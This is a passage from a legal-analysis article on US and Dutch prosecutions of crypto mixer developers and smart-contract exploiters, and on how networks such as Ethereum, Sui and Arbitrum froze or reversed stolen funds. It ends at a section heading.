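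The judge never had to decide the point, because Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025, while Storm's trial was under way. They admitted conspiring to run a business that transmitted money they knew came from crime, and prosecutors dropped the laundering charge, which carried up to 20 years. Rodriguez got five years in prison, the maximum for the remaining charge, and Hill got four.

Their guilty pleas are poor evidence of what the law means, because a defendant facing 25 years in prison may accept five even if he has a decent legal argument. The evidence about their intentions was also unusually damaging. Prosecutors said the defendants had courted criminals as customers, including on a darknet forum.

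### The verdict on Storm

Storm's trial lasted nearly four weeks. On August 6, 2025, the jury found him guilty on the money transmitting charge and deadlocked on the other two. According to the Justice Department, prosecutors showed that he knew criminals were sending more than $1 billion through Tornado Cash. That is roughly a seventh of the $7.4 billion in Ether that people had deposited by mid-2022. The department didn't mention the two deadlocked charges in its announcement of the conviction.

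The split makes sense if some jurors believed that Storm knew about the criminals but didn't mean to help them. The money transmitting charge required prosecutors to show that he knew the money was criminal, while the laundering charge required them to show that he had agreed with others to launder it. But juries don't explain their verdicts, and this one may have compromised.

The verdict also doesn't show what the jurors thought Storm controlled. The original indictment described his alleged control in detail, but prosecutors replaced it before the trial with a version that left out the factual allegations, as MLex's *Superseding indictment filed in Tornado Cash co-founder's US case* (2024) reports. The jurors may have convicted him because of the website, the relayers, the profits or all three.

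The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) concludes that developers should ask a lawyer whether they are money transmitters and, if so, get a license. That is sensible advice, but following it wouldn't have prevented Storm's conviction, because the part of the law under which the jury convicted him applies to licensed businesses too, despite the name of the offense.

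Failla let Storm remain free. She said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play" and that the conviction raised perhaps the most interesting legal issues in the case, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026).

### The acquittal motion and the second trial

In September 2025, Storm asked Failla to acquit him on all three charges, which a judge may do if no reasonable jury could convict on the evidence. His lawyers argued that failing to prevent a crime isn't the same as agreeing to help with it.

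At a hearing on April 9, 2026, Failla pressed prosecutors on where the crime began. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that one of them, Ben Arad, agreed that merely creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. When she asked about merely maintaining it, he appeared to say that it was, because a mixer hides dirty money better when it also contains plenty of clean money. Failla told him, "You were doing better before you started talking." By his reasoning, serving honest customers could count as helping criminals.

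Arad was right about how mixers work, but his argument would make far too many people guilty. Honest users also add to the crowd that hides stolen money, and Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor caused a stir by implying that they might be liable too. A narrower argument would have been that Storm kept improving the service after he learned that particular thieves were using it.

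The defense had also gained a possible precedent in *Cox v. Sony*. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' music piracy merely for continuing to serve people it knew were pirates. Prosecutors told Failla that Storm's conduct bore "no resemblance" to the provider's, according to Inner City Press (2026). *Cox* is a civil copyright case, so she doesn't have to follow it here, but the Court's narrow view of liability for serving known wrongdoers is still awkward for the prosecution.

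Storm's lawyers also say that prosecutors tried him in the wrong place. He lives in Washington State, and the links to New York were payments to a business partner with a Manhattan bank account and messages to an investor who was in the city. A judge in the same court had already thrown out verdicts against a crypto trader partly on such grounds. However, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has since upheld Sterlingov's conviction and found that prosecutors had adequately tied his conduct to that city. Storm's prosecutors have cited the ruling to Failla. It may well help their argument about location, but it has little bearing on whether someone who never holds customers' money can be a money transmitter.

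Failla's reasons will therefore matter as much as the result. If she acquits Storm because the evidence didn't show a crime, developers of similar software will have a useful precedent. If she rules only that New York was the wrong place for the trial, prosecutors could try again elsewhere, and the question of control would remain open.

In March 2026, prosecutors said they would retry Storm on the two deadlocked charges. Failla scheduled the second trial for October 26, 2026, unless Storm won his motion first, and later moved it to April 26, 2027. No ruling on the motion was public by early December 2026, and she had not yet sentenced him on the charge on which he was convicted.

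### The Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Pertsev fared worse. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, as prosecutors had requested.

Dutch law punishes anyone who conceals the origin of money from crime, so the Dutch judges didn't need to decide whether Pertsev was a money transmitter. They found that Tornado Cash conceals the origin of such money automatically whenever someone puts it through the service. Because the program works as its makers designed it, the judges attributed the concealment to them. Pertsev said that he had wanted to protect privacy and couldn't control what users did. The court answered that he and his partners had chosen to build a service with strong anonymity and no real barriers to criminals, then carried on after the abuse became obvious. On this view, the developers can't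 use their lack of control as a defense, because it resulted from their own design choices.

Dutch rules on intent also made the case easier to prove. Under Dutch law, a person can intend a result by knowingly accepting a considerable chance that it will happen. To convict someone of conspiracy, an American jury has to find an actual agreement. Someone who releases a mixer, expects thieves to use it and doesn't much care could be guilty of laundering in the Netherlands but not of conspiring to launder in New York.

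The argument about design is the most direct answer any court has given to developers who say they can't stop their own program. But it needs a limit, because the maker of an encrypted messaging app also designs it so that only the participants can read the messages, knowing that some users will be criminals. The Dutch judges distinguished Tornado Cash mainly by its nature and the scale of the abuse. These criteria separate the extreme cases but give little guidance to a developer whose software has mostly honest users, as Tornado Cash's defenders say it does.

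Pertsev left prison in February 2025, with an electronic monitor, to prepare his appeal. The appeal was still pending in April 2026, according to DL News.

### Why Uniswap's developers won

Failla reached a very different result in *Risley v. Uniswap*, a civil case. Anyone can list a new token on Uniswap, and Nessa Risley and other customers had lost money on fraudulent ones. They couldn't identify the fraudsters, so they sued Uniswap Labs, the company that developed the software, along with its founder and investors.

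Failla dismissed the suit in August 2023, a week after Storm's arrest. She wrote that it "defies logic" to hold the author of a platform's code liable under securities law for somebody else's misuse of the platform. She compared the claim to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone had used it to rob a bank. The Second Circuit upheld her dismissal of the securities claims in February 2025 but sent some state-law claims back to her, and she dismissed those in 2026.

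The two cases are compatible. Risley's lawyers relied mainly on securities laws that apply to sellers and parties to a contract, and they did not show that Uniswap's developers had knowingly helped any particular fraudster. Prosecutors said that Storm knew about specific thefts and that victims had pleaded with him for help. But the developers' control over the software was similar in both cases. No one could change Uniswap's core contracts either, and its developers ran the most popular website for using them.

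| Service | Who could move a customer's money | What the defendants ran | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Fog | The operator | Everything | Conviction upheld, 150 months |
| Samourai Wallet | The customer | The server that arranged the mixes | Guilty pleas, five and four years |
| Tornado Cash (Storm) | Whoever had the password | The website and relayer system | Guilty on one charge, no verdict on two |
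| Uniswap | The customer | The main website | Civil claims dismissed |

Control of customers' money doesn't explain all of these outcomes, since Samourai's founders went to prison without having it. The Samourai and Tornado Cash cases, unlike Uniswap's, included evidence that the developers knew about particular criminals and kept serving them.

### A change of policy in Washington

In April 2025, while Storm was awaiting trial, Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, sent Justice Department prosecutors a memo telling them to stop targeting mixers for the acts of their end users. The memo also restricted charges based on a failure to register. A month later, prosecutors dropped that part of Storm's case but went ahead with the rest. Digital Money Box's *Tornado Cash Trial Concludes* points out that Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, didn't mention the memo when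 he announced the conviction.

The department went further on August 21, two weeks after the verdict, when Matthew Galeotti, who was running its criminal division, told an industry audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said the department would not approve new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money if the software was truly decentralized, did nothing but automate transactions between users, and gave nobody else custody and control of their assets.

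Galeotti's policy comes close to the control test that Failla had rejected. It covers only new charges, so it didn't end Storm's case, and seven months later the department asked to try him again. The policy could also be hard to apply, since prosecutors would presumably say that Tornado Cash, with its website and relayer system, was never "truly decentralized". A future administration can also withdraw the policy at any time, possibly in time to charge people for software they wrote while it was in force.

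FinCEN has also retreated, withdrawing its October 2023 proposal to treat cryptocurrency mixing as a major money laundering concern. The proposal would have required banks and exchanges to report transactions they suspected of involving a foreign mixer, even when the customer only wanted privacy. It would probably have led many exchanges to turn away anyone who had used a mixer, though it would not have banned mixers or made their authors liable.

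Only Congress can give developers lasting protection. The best-known proposal, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, would exclude developers who can't control users' assets from being treated as money transmitters. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025, by 294 votes to 134, as part of the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a separate version in January 2026. A third bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would add the control test to Section 1960 itself.

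The Senate had passed none of these by early 2026, and the senior Republican and Democrat on its Judiciary Committee objected that the developer protections would weaken an important law against money laundering. Their concern has some merit. A rule based only on control would protect a developer who advertises a mixer to thieves as much as one who has never had contact with them. Prosecutors could still charge the first developer with conspiracy to launder money, but that was one of the charges on which they failed to persuade the jury in Storm's case.

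### Would liability deter harm or useful software?

Officials have presented these prosecutions partly as warnings. When Storm was arrested, Attorney General Merrick Garland said the charges should warn people who think cryptocurrency can hide their crimes, and he specifically mentioned mixers.

There is a good argument for prosecuting authors as a warning to others. The law may be able to influence an immutable program only by influencing its author before release. The founders of Tornado Cash also made millions of dollars, so their decision wasn't purely principled. A real risk of prison might lead the next team to screen deposits or keep some means of responding to thefts.

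The growth of Railgun, the rival mixer that screens deposits, fits this argument. But for much of that time, sanctions were also driving customers away from Tornado Cash, so it is hard to say how much the prosecutions contributed.

Critics reply that the threat also reaches people who have nothing to do with crime. Days after the Samourai arrests, the French company Acinq announced it would withdraw Phoenix, a bitcoin wallet that is used for everyday payments and is not a mixer, from American app stores. Acinq brought it back in April 2025, around the time of the Blanche memo. In January 2025 a developer named Michael Lewellen, with Coin Center's support, asked a Texas court to declare that he could lawfully release a crowdfunding program that never takes control of donors' money. He said he was holding it back because he was afraid of being prosecuted. The government answered that he faced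 no real threat of prosecution.

These are only two examples, and Lewellen had an obvious reason to stress his fears in a lawsuit. Nobody seems to have measured how many projects developers have abandoned, or how many of those would have been useful. Still, the Phoenix case is fairly persuasive, because a company gave up American customers when the legal risk rose and returned when it fell.

Much of this harm comes from uncertainty about the law. If developers knew that they would be liable only for helping criminals they knew about, most of them could continue their work without much worry. Instead, American developers have a judge's ruling that control is unnecessary, Treasury guidance that suggests otherwise, and a Justice Department policy that the department could withdraw. A company with lawyers may decide to stay out of the market, while a determined criminal can publish the same code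 anonymously, as Bitcoin's inventor did, and leave prosecutors with nobody to charge.

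## Prosecuting people who exploited smart contracts

American prosecutors have also charged people who took money out of smart contracts that others had written. Typically, such a person notices that a contract will pay out far more than its developers intended, and sends it the transactions that trigger the payout. He doesn't need anyone's password, and the contract does exactly what its code provides. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought three such cases to trial between 2024 and 2026. Judges threw out two of them, partly because they found no lie that could support a fraud conviction. The third ended in a quick conviction, on a charge that doesn't seem to require a lie.

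### The "code is law" defense

People accused of exploiting smart contracts often say that "code is law". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes this as the theory that anything a person does on blockchain software is permissible if it follows the logic of the code. If a borrower uses a mistake in a lending contract to withdraw ten times what she should, she has done nothing wrong under this theory, because the depositors chose a service with no bank manager, could have read the code first, and accepted the risk of mistakes. Someone claiming to have drained The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum, made this argument in an anonymous letter in 2016.

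People can't exempt themselves from criminal law by doing business through a program, and leaving a flaw in the code isn't consent to theft, so the slogan is wrong if taken literally. A more modest version is harder to answer. Many crimes depend on a false statement, a broken promise or a lack of permission. When the victim is a bank, prosecutors can look for these in the loan application and the account terms. If a service has published only its code, they may have nothing similar to show a jury.

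Prosecutors reply that the technology makes no difference. "Stealing from a crypto exchange is stealing," said Jay Clayton, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, in *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. But federal law has no general crime of stealing from a private person, so federal prosecutors tend to charge wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by false statements or promises. The falsehood must also be "material", meaning that it could influence the decision of whoever it is aimed at. This charge fits someone who deceives people by email much better than someone who deals only with a program.

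### Mango Markets

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading service. He traded with himself to push up the price of the service's token, MNGO, then borrowed other users' cryptocurrency against his inflated position. Prosecutors said he never meant to repay the loans.

Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on May 23, 2025, but Eisenberg stayed in prison because he had pleaded guilty to possessing child sexual abuse material that investigators found when they arrested him.

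Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge thought the prosecutors' links to New York, including a Mango user in Poughkeepsie and an outside vendor in Manhattan, were too weak. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) notes that judges rarely overturn a jury's verdict, especially for this reason. Prosecutors only have to show that the location was more likely right than wrong.

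Prosecutors usually know where a crime against a stock exchange took place, because the exchange has a head office and a data center, but this is much harder to tell for a service that runs on computers all over the world. A ruling that the case was brought in the wrong place is only a limited victory for a defendant. Subramanian did not find Eisenberg innocent of manipulation, and prosecutors could in principle have charged him again elsewhere, presumably in Puerto Rico, which has its own federal court.

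Subramanian went further on wire fraud and acquitted Eisenberg because the evidence didn't show a false statement. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge found that Mango had no rules or instructions about borrowing, didn't prohibit manipulation, and didn't formally require borrowers to repay their loans or keep enough collateral. It had only a button marked "borrow", which Subramanian wrote could just as well have been labeled "access collateral".

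Prosecutors also argued that by pressing the button, Eisenberg implied that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian answered that the platform had measured the collateral's "actual value" by itself, so Eisenberg hadn't said anything untrue about it. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because the platform had measured a market price that Eisenberg had just inflated by trading with himself. The stronger argument for Eisenberg is that he made no claim to the platform about the price. If his trades misled anyone, they misled people watching the market, and the manipulation charge was a more natural way to deal with that.

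The prosecutors appealed, arguing in a brief filed on December 22, 2025, that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay and that Subramanian had ignored Mango's user guide. According to DL News, the guide said borrowers had to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio", a measure of their collateral, above zero until they repaid. That seems to contradict the judge's finding that Mango had no such requirements, so the appeal may depend partly on how much weight the court gives the guide. The prosecutors added that fraud doesn't require a contract, since courts regularly convict people who attract investors with promises that aren't in any contract. No decision on the appeal was public by early December 2026.

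Lawyers have read the acquittal in two ways. WeirFoulds, a law firm, takes it to mean that Eisenberg could not have made false representations to influence the smart contract because the contract was automated. WilmerHale, another law firm, puts more emphasis on Mango's lack of rules. If the lack of rules was the problem, similar services can protect their users by publishing terms that forbid manipulation and require repayment, but no terms will help if the problem was automation. Subramanian considered what "borrow" did or didn't imply, which fits WilmerHale's reading better, although he also accepted Eisenberg's description of Mango as "permissionless and automatic".

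### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from three traders in 12 seconds. Prosecutors said the brothers used bait transactions to lure the traders' bots into buying tokens that were hard to resell, and made the bots lose money on those trades by exploiting a bug in software that most Ethereum validators used.

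The victims were not very sympathetic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg story, reports that the brothers designed their scheme to exploit traders who carry out "sandwich attacks". In these, a bot detects that somebody is about to buy a token, buys first to raise the price, and sells immediately afterwards at the other buyer's expense. The brothers said that outwitting such traders was fair play in an unregulated market. After a three-week trial in 2025, the jurors could not agree on the charges of wire fraud and related conspiracies. They told Judge Jessica Clarke that the case had put them under great emotional strain and that some had broken down in tears.

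The brothers then asked Clarke to acquit them. DL News' *MEV bros point to Eisenberg acquittal in high-stakes hearing* describes a hearing in March 2026 at which the lawyers argued about whether a proposed transaction contains a promise. Prosecutors said that the brothers had offered one trade and switched it for another. Patrick Looby, a lawyer for James, replied that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades. He compared the case to Eisenberg's because neither Ethereum nor the validator software had terms of service.

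The brothers had incurred slashing, a penalty in which Ethereum takes some of a validator's collateral for misbehavior. Clarke asked Looby whether slashing didn't "operate like a rule", and he said that it was only a "disincentive".

His answer is less evasive than it sounds. A driver may lose the same amount to a parking fee, which buys the use of a space, as to a parking fine, which punishes breaking a rule. Code that takes away a validator's money doesn't settle whether the loss is a fee or a fine. The people who designed slashing certainly meant it as a punishment, which favors the prosecution. But even if the brothers broke a rule, that would be fraud only if they had promised to follow it or had said something false along the way.

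Prosecutor Danielle Kudla said that terms of service were irrelevant because the case was about "deception, tricks, misrepresentations on the blockchain". According to the software's specifications, it was designed to stop validators from altering blocks, and the organization that made it fixed the bug within 24 hours. The bots' owners had testified that they would never have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen. All of this is good evidence that the brothers acted against the wishes of everyone else involved, but it doesn't show that they made a false statement.

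On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers. She found no false statement in the trades and noted that they had not traded on "a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had committed a crime that prosecutors hadn't charged.

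The brothers had sent one plainly false piece of information to one of the relays that pass blocks to validators. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false data had no effect on what the relay's software did. The falsehood was therefore not material, because it could not change the outcome.

That reasoning could protect many exploits. A program that checks data properly rejects false data before anyone loses money, and if it doesn't check, the thief can say that the false data made no difference. Only a deception that passes a real check, such as using a stolen password, would clearly count as a material lie to a program. Prosecutors could reply that the legal test is whether a statement was *capable* of influencing a decision, and that a person in the relay's position would have cared. But the relay's owner had handed the decision to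 software that ignored the data.

Coin Center had told the court that the prosecution would impose a "novel and alien code of conduct" on validators and scare people away from the work. That seems exaggerated. Very few validators set traps for other people's bots, and the rest would have learned little about their ordinary duties from a conviction.

Prosecutors can't appeal in the brothers' case as they have in Eisenberg's. The Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same crime, so the government generally can't appeal an acquittal if winning would lead to a new trial. Eisenberg's jury had already found him guilty, so an appeals court could restore that verdict without a new trial, but the brothers' jury never reached a verdict. Of the two cases, only Eisenberg's therefore allows higher judges to decide whether the trial judges understood fraud correctly.

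### Why the Uranium Finance case succeeded

In April 2021, Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, twice exploited flaws in the smart contracts of Uranium Finance, a decentralized exchange. He withdrew about $1.4 million in the first hack and $53.3 million in the second, and the exchange shut down for lack of funds.

He laundered the money partly through Tornado Cash and spent much of it on collectibles. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, these included a $500,000 trading card and a piece of the Wright brothers' airplane that Neil Armstrong had taken to the moon. In February 2025, investigators seized cryptocurrency then worth about $31 million. The charges became public in March 2026, days before the fifth anniversary of the first hack. Federal charges must usually be brought within five years.

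The jury convicted him on October 7, 2026, after a six-day trial and about two hours of deliberation, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. News reports called the crimes fraud and money laundering. The fraud was computer fraud, and prosecutors had not charged wire fraud.

Spalletta's lawyers argued in closing that the exchange had not suffered any "damage", according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*. That suggests he was accused of breaking the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, that makes it a crime to intentionally cause damage without authorization by sending a command to a computer. Damage includes any impairment of the "integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system. Under that provision, the prosecution doesn't need to prove that anyone made or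 believed a false statement.

The defense argument had some basis, since a contract that has paid out all its money still has the same code and will run again if somebody refills it. But a juror could easily think that an exchange with nothing left to trade is no longer available to its customers.

Spalletta's own words were also unusually strong evidence against him. About two weeks after the first hack, he wrote to someone, "I did a crypto heist," and explained that he had exploited a bug. Calling it a heist made it difficult for him to claim that the code entitled him to the money. According to *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist* (McClallen, 2026), he then pressed Uranium into letting him keep about $386,000 as a "bug bounty", the kind of reward that companies pay to people who report flaws, in exchange for returning the rest. Prosecutors called the bounty a sham and the negotiation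 extortion.

His lawyers don't seem to have relied much on that claim. At the start of the trial, they argued that the government couldn't prove "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. A defendant who says he wasn't the hacker can't easily add that the hack was a legitimate trading strategy. The verdict therefore doesn't show how a jury would respond to a well-argued "code is law" defense.

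The choice of charge is probably the most important legal difference between Spalletta's case and the others. His conduct looked worse, which may have helped prosecutors with the jury, but Eisenberg's jury convicted too. Judge Subramanian later overturned Eisenberg's fraud conviction because the government had not proved a false statement. Prosecutors charged Spalletta ten months after that ruling and may well have had it in mind. The charge could still fail on appeal, since higher courts may take a different view of whether emptying a contract damages a computer.

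### Can anyone deceive software?

People were cheating machines long before blockchains. If a man gets a drink by putting a worthless metal disc into a vending machine, people naturally say he tricked the machine, although it never believed anything. Some legislatures have settled the matter directly. New York specifically makes it a crime to use such discs, and under the Fraud Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, a person can make a false representation to a device even if no human is involved.

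American wire fraud law has no similar provision. In the Eisenberg appeal, prosecutors compared Mango's algorithm to the programs that banks use to approve loans. The comparison is partly right. Someone who lies about his salary on an online loan form is surely committing fraud even if no employee reads it, because the program applies the bank's policy and he is in effect lying to the bank. So automation can't be a complete defense, and the broad reading of Subramanian's ruling would wrongly excuse such lies if courts applied it to banks.

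A borrower who lies about his salary makes a false statement, but Eisenberg didn't have to answer any questions to borrow from Mango. A closer comparison would be a customer who answers every question honestly and receives ten times the loan he asked for because the bank's program misplaces a decimal point. If he keeps the money, he may have committed theft, but he hasn't lied to anyone.

The comparison to a bank also assumes that there are people behind the program, as a lender is behind its loan policy. Prosecutors stressed that people controlled Mango's algorithm and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's scheme. Those people might count as the ones he deceived. No one has that control over an immutable contract like Tornado Cash's pools, so the program would not be applying a lender's policy, and the only people who could be deceived would be its users.

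Treating the users as the victims often makes more sense, since they lose the money, but the exploiter may never have communicated with them. Mango's depositors, for example, had put their money into a common pool and took no part in the decision to lend it to Eisenberg. The bot owners fit the role of victim better, because the brothers aimed the bait specifically at their bots. But bait need not contain a lie. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand means to mislead the table but makes no false statement about his cards. Clarke evidently saw the bait transactions similarly.

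### Charges that don't depend on deception

Prosecutors have several other charges available, each with a gap of its own.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Main difficulty with smart contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | A material false statement or promise | The program may not ask for any statement |
| Computer damage | Intentional, unauthorized harm to data, a program or a system | The code may be intact and still running |
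| Price manipulation | Deliberately creating an artificial price | Many exploits don't involve prices |
| Theft under state law | Taking property without the owner's consent | Depositors arguably consented to whatever the code does |
| Money laundering | Dealing with the proceeds of another crime | It fails if no other crime is proved |

The computer damage charge has the best record in these three cases, but victims have had trouble suing under the same law. Law Street Media's *N.D. Cal. Judge Refuses to Let Mint Mobile Off the Hook* reports that William Alsup, a federal judge in California, dismissed a customer's claim under that law against the phone company Mint Mobile because losing cryptocurrency was not a loss related to a computer or system. Alsup was applying the law's requirements for a private lawsuit, and Spalletta had taken the money directly from the exchange's own program.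 Still, Alsup's ruling shows why a defense lawyer would argue that stealing money is not the same as damaging a computer.

An exploiter can also invoke "code is law" to argue that a public contract authorizes anyone to send it any transaction it will accept. This defense is weaker against a charge of computer damage than against one of wire fraud, because permission to use a system doesn't include permission to damage it.

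Price manipulation fits what Eisenberg did better than wire fraud does. He traded with himself to move a price, and prosecutors can prove manipulation without showing that he told Mango anything false. The jury convicted him of manipulation, and Subramanian overturned the conviction only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. But the charge would have been useless against Spalletta, whose second and much larger hack relied on an error in how much the contract let people withdraw.

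Regulators can pursue manipulation too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stocks and other investments, and the CFTC both sued Eisenberg over Mango in January 2023, and both suits were still open after his acquittal, according to Digital Money Box's *Judge overturns fraud convictions in Mango Markets exploit case*. Regulators can't send anyone to prison, but they can seek fines and repayment. They only have to show that their account is more likely than not, so the acquittal doesn't prevent either agency from winning.

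Unlike the wire fraud prosecutors, the SEC and the CFTC have to prove that the case falls within their jurisdiction. The SEC must show that MNGO was a security, and the CFTC must show that the trading involved a commodity or a derivative such as a futures contract. Both are therefore poorly placed to pursue a thief who drains a smart contract without involving any market they regulate.

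## Stopping or reversing code that is already running

Prosecutors charged Jonathan Spalletta almost five years after he emptied Uranium Finance, long after the exchange had closed. Saving the money requires much faster action and control over the blockchain, the contract or the token. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) states that blockchain accounts generally can't be frozen and that transactions can't be halted or reversed. That is normally true, but people have done all three when enough of a network's operators agreed or when somebody had kept a key.

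The cases below run from a change to a whole blockchain down to freezes of individual tokens.

| Theft | Who intervened | Court order? | Time from theft to action | Amount secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Most of Ethereum's miners and users | No | 33 days | All of the stolen Ether |
| Cetus, 2025 | Sui's validators | No | Same day to freeze, a week to approve recovery | $162 million of $223 million |
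| Kelp DAO, 2026 | A 12-member council on Arbitrum | No | 3 days | $71 million of $292 million |
| Wormhole, 2022 | The company behind the Oasis application | Yes | About a year | Around 90 percent |
| Binance, 2026 | Tether and Circle | Not at first | About 40 minutes to the first freezes | Over $2.3 billion of about $6.4 billion |

### The DAO and the split in Ethereum

In June 2016 someone used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum, to take about 3.6 million Ether. This was a third of the fund, worth $50 million to $60 million, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a review by the law firm Travers Smith of ways to recover stolen cryptocurrency. The fund's rules prevented the thief from spending the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond.

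Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners, who then did the work of today's validators, should refuse any transaction involving the stolen Ether. They dropped the idea after researchers showed that attackers could use it to clog the network. The alternative was a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that takes effect only for people who install the new software. This one made a single exception to the normal rules. At a chosen block, it would move The DAO's Ether to a new contract, where investors could claim their share, without needing the thief's key. The fork changed only the balances and left the theft in the ledger, although people often say that it rewrote Ethereum's history.

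In a nonbinding online poll weighted by Ether, about 87 percent of the votes were in favor, but holders of only about 5 percent of all Ether took part. The outcome instead depended on which software people chose to run, and on July 20 most of them switched to the new version.

A minority refused because they thought a network that had reversed one theft would face demands to reverse others. They kept running the old software, and their blockchain became Ethereum Classic, where the thief still owned the stolen coins. Anyone who held Ether before the split now had coins on both blockchains. Travers Smith points out that the version with the forced transfer kept the Ethereum name and most of the users.

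Ethereum has not done this again. In 2018 Ether holders voted against restoring more than 500,000 Ether that a bug had locked up, and the developers didn't go ahead. When hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, some people called for Ethereum to reverse the theft, without success.

The DAO theft was unusually easy to undo because the thief hadn't spent anything. Once stolen Ether has passed to people who know nothing about the theft, reversing the theft means taking it from them. A split would also cause more trouble now. If Ethereum split in two, every dollar-backed token would exist on both chains, but its issuer would still have only one dollar for each pair. The issuer would have to choose which copy to honor, and most financial services would probably have to follow its choice.

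Other networks have gone further than Ethereum did. On August 30, 2026, the validators of Cronos, a blockchain backed by the company Crypto.com, discarded about 11,000 blocks to undo a $74 million exploit of the lending service Tectonic. The rollback erased nearly two hours of transactions (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*), including payments that had nothing to do with the exploit. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum couldn't do the same.

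### Sui's validators and the Cetus theft

Validators can also refuse to process a thief's transactions without changing the ledger. On Ethereum, a partial boycott of Tornado Cash delayed transactions by only minutes, but validators on the smaller network Sui carried out a complete boycott.

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, a decentralized exchange on Sui. Sui's validators stopped processing transactions from the attacker's two accounts, which froze $162 million, but roughly $61 million had already reached Ethereum, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*.

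The validators froze the attacker's accounts without a court order or a formal vote. They then voted on whether to upgrade Sui's software so that a chosen address could act as those accounts for exactly two transactions. The Sui Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the network, set the rules for the vote. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to the tokens staked with it, including other people's. The upgrade needed a majority of the votes cast and turnout above 50 percent. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended early.

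The money went to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec each held two. Cetus planned to repay its customers in full by combining this money with its own treasury funds and a loan from the foundation.

The foundation left its own stake out of the vote to stay neutral, but it organized the vote and had a financial interest in the result because it was lending money to Cetus. Ordinary token holders could influence the outcome only by moving their stake to a validator who agreed with them, and they had a few days to do it.

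In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compared the vote to the one that split Ethereum. Sui didn't split, but some people objected strongly. The investor Justin Bons accused the validators of colluding to censor transactions and said Sui was centralized. His description of what the validators did is hard to dispute, even if it was a good idea. If about a hundred validators can agree within hours to block one account, they could do the same to someone else's.

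*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add that ability with fairly small changes.

### Arbitrum's council

Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum that processes transactions more cheaply. Its token holders elect a Security Council of 12 people, and any nine of them can change the network's software in an emergency.

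On April 18, 2026, attackers took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, another DeFi service, and moved part of it to Arbitrum. Three days later the council transferred 30,766 Ether, worth about $71 million, out of an attacker's account without the attacker's key. Travers Smith reports that the rest of the network kept running normally. One council member described "countless hours" of technical, ethical and political debate. Law enforcement advised the council, but no court ordered it to act.

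The council could not decide by itself who should get the money. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the funds could move again only after a decision by Arbitrum's token holders. This division of labor is sensible because it lets a small group act before the money disappears while giving the larger group of token holders time to decide who owns it.

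The council's power was part of Arbitrum's published design, but Travers Smith thinks many users may not have known about it. They tend to see such a network as infrastructure, like Ethereum itself, and don't expect anyone to be able to empty an account on it. The lawyers think courts may now be willing to order people with such power to return stolen assets. An English court had already given an order like this to a company that ran a single application.

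### The High Court and Oasis

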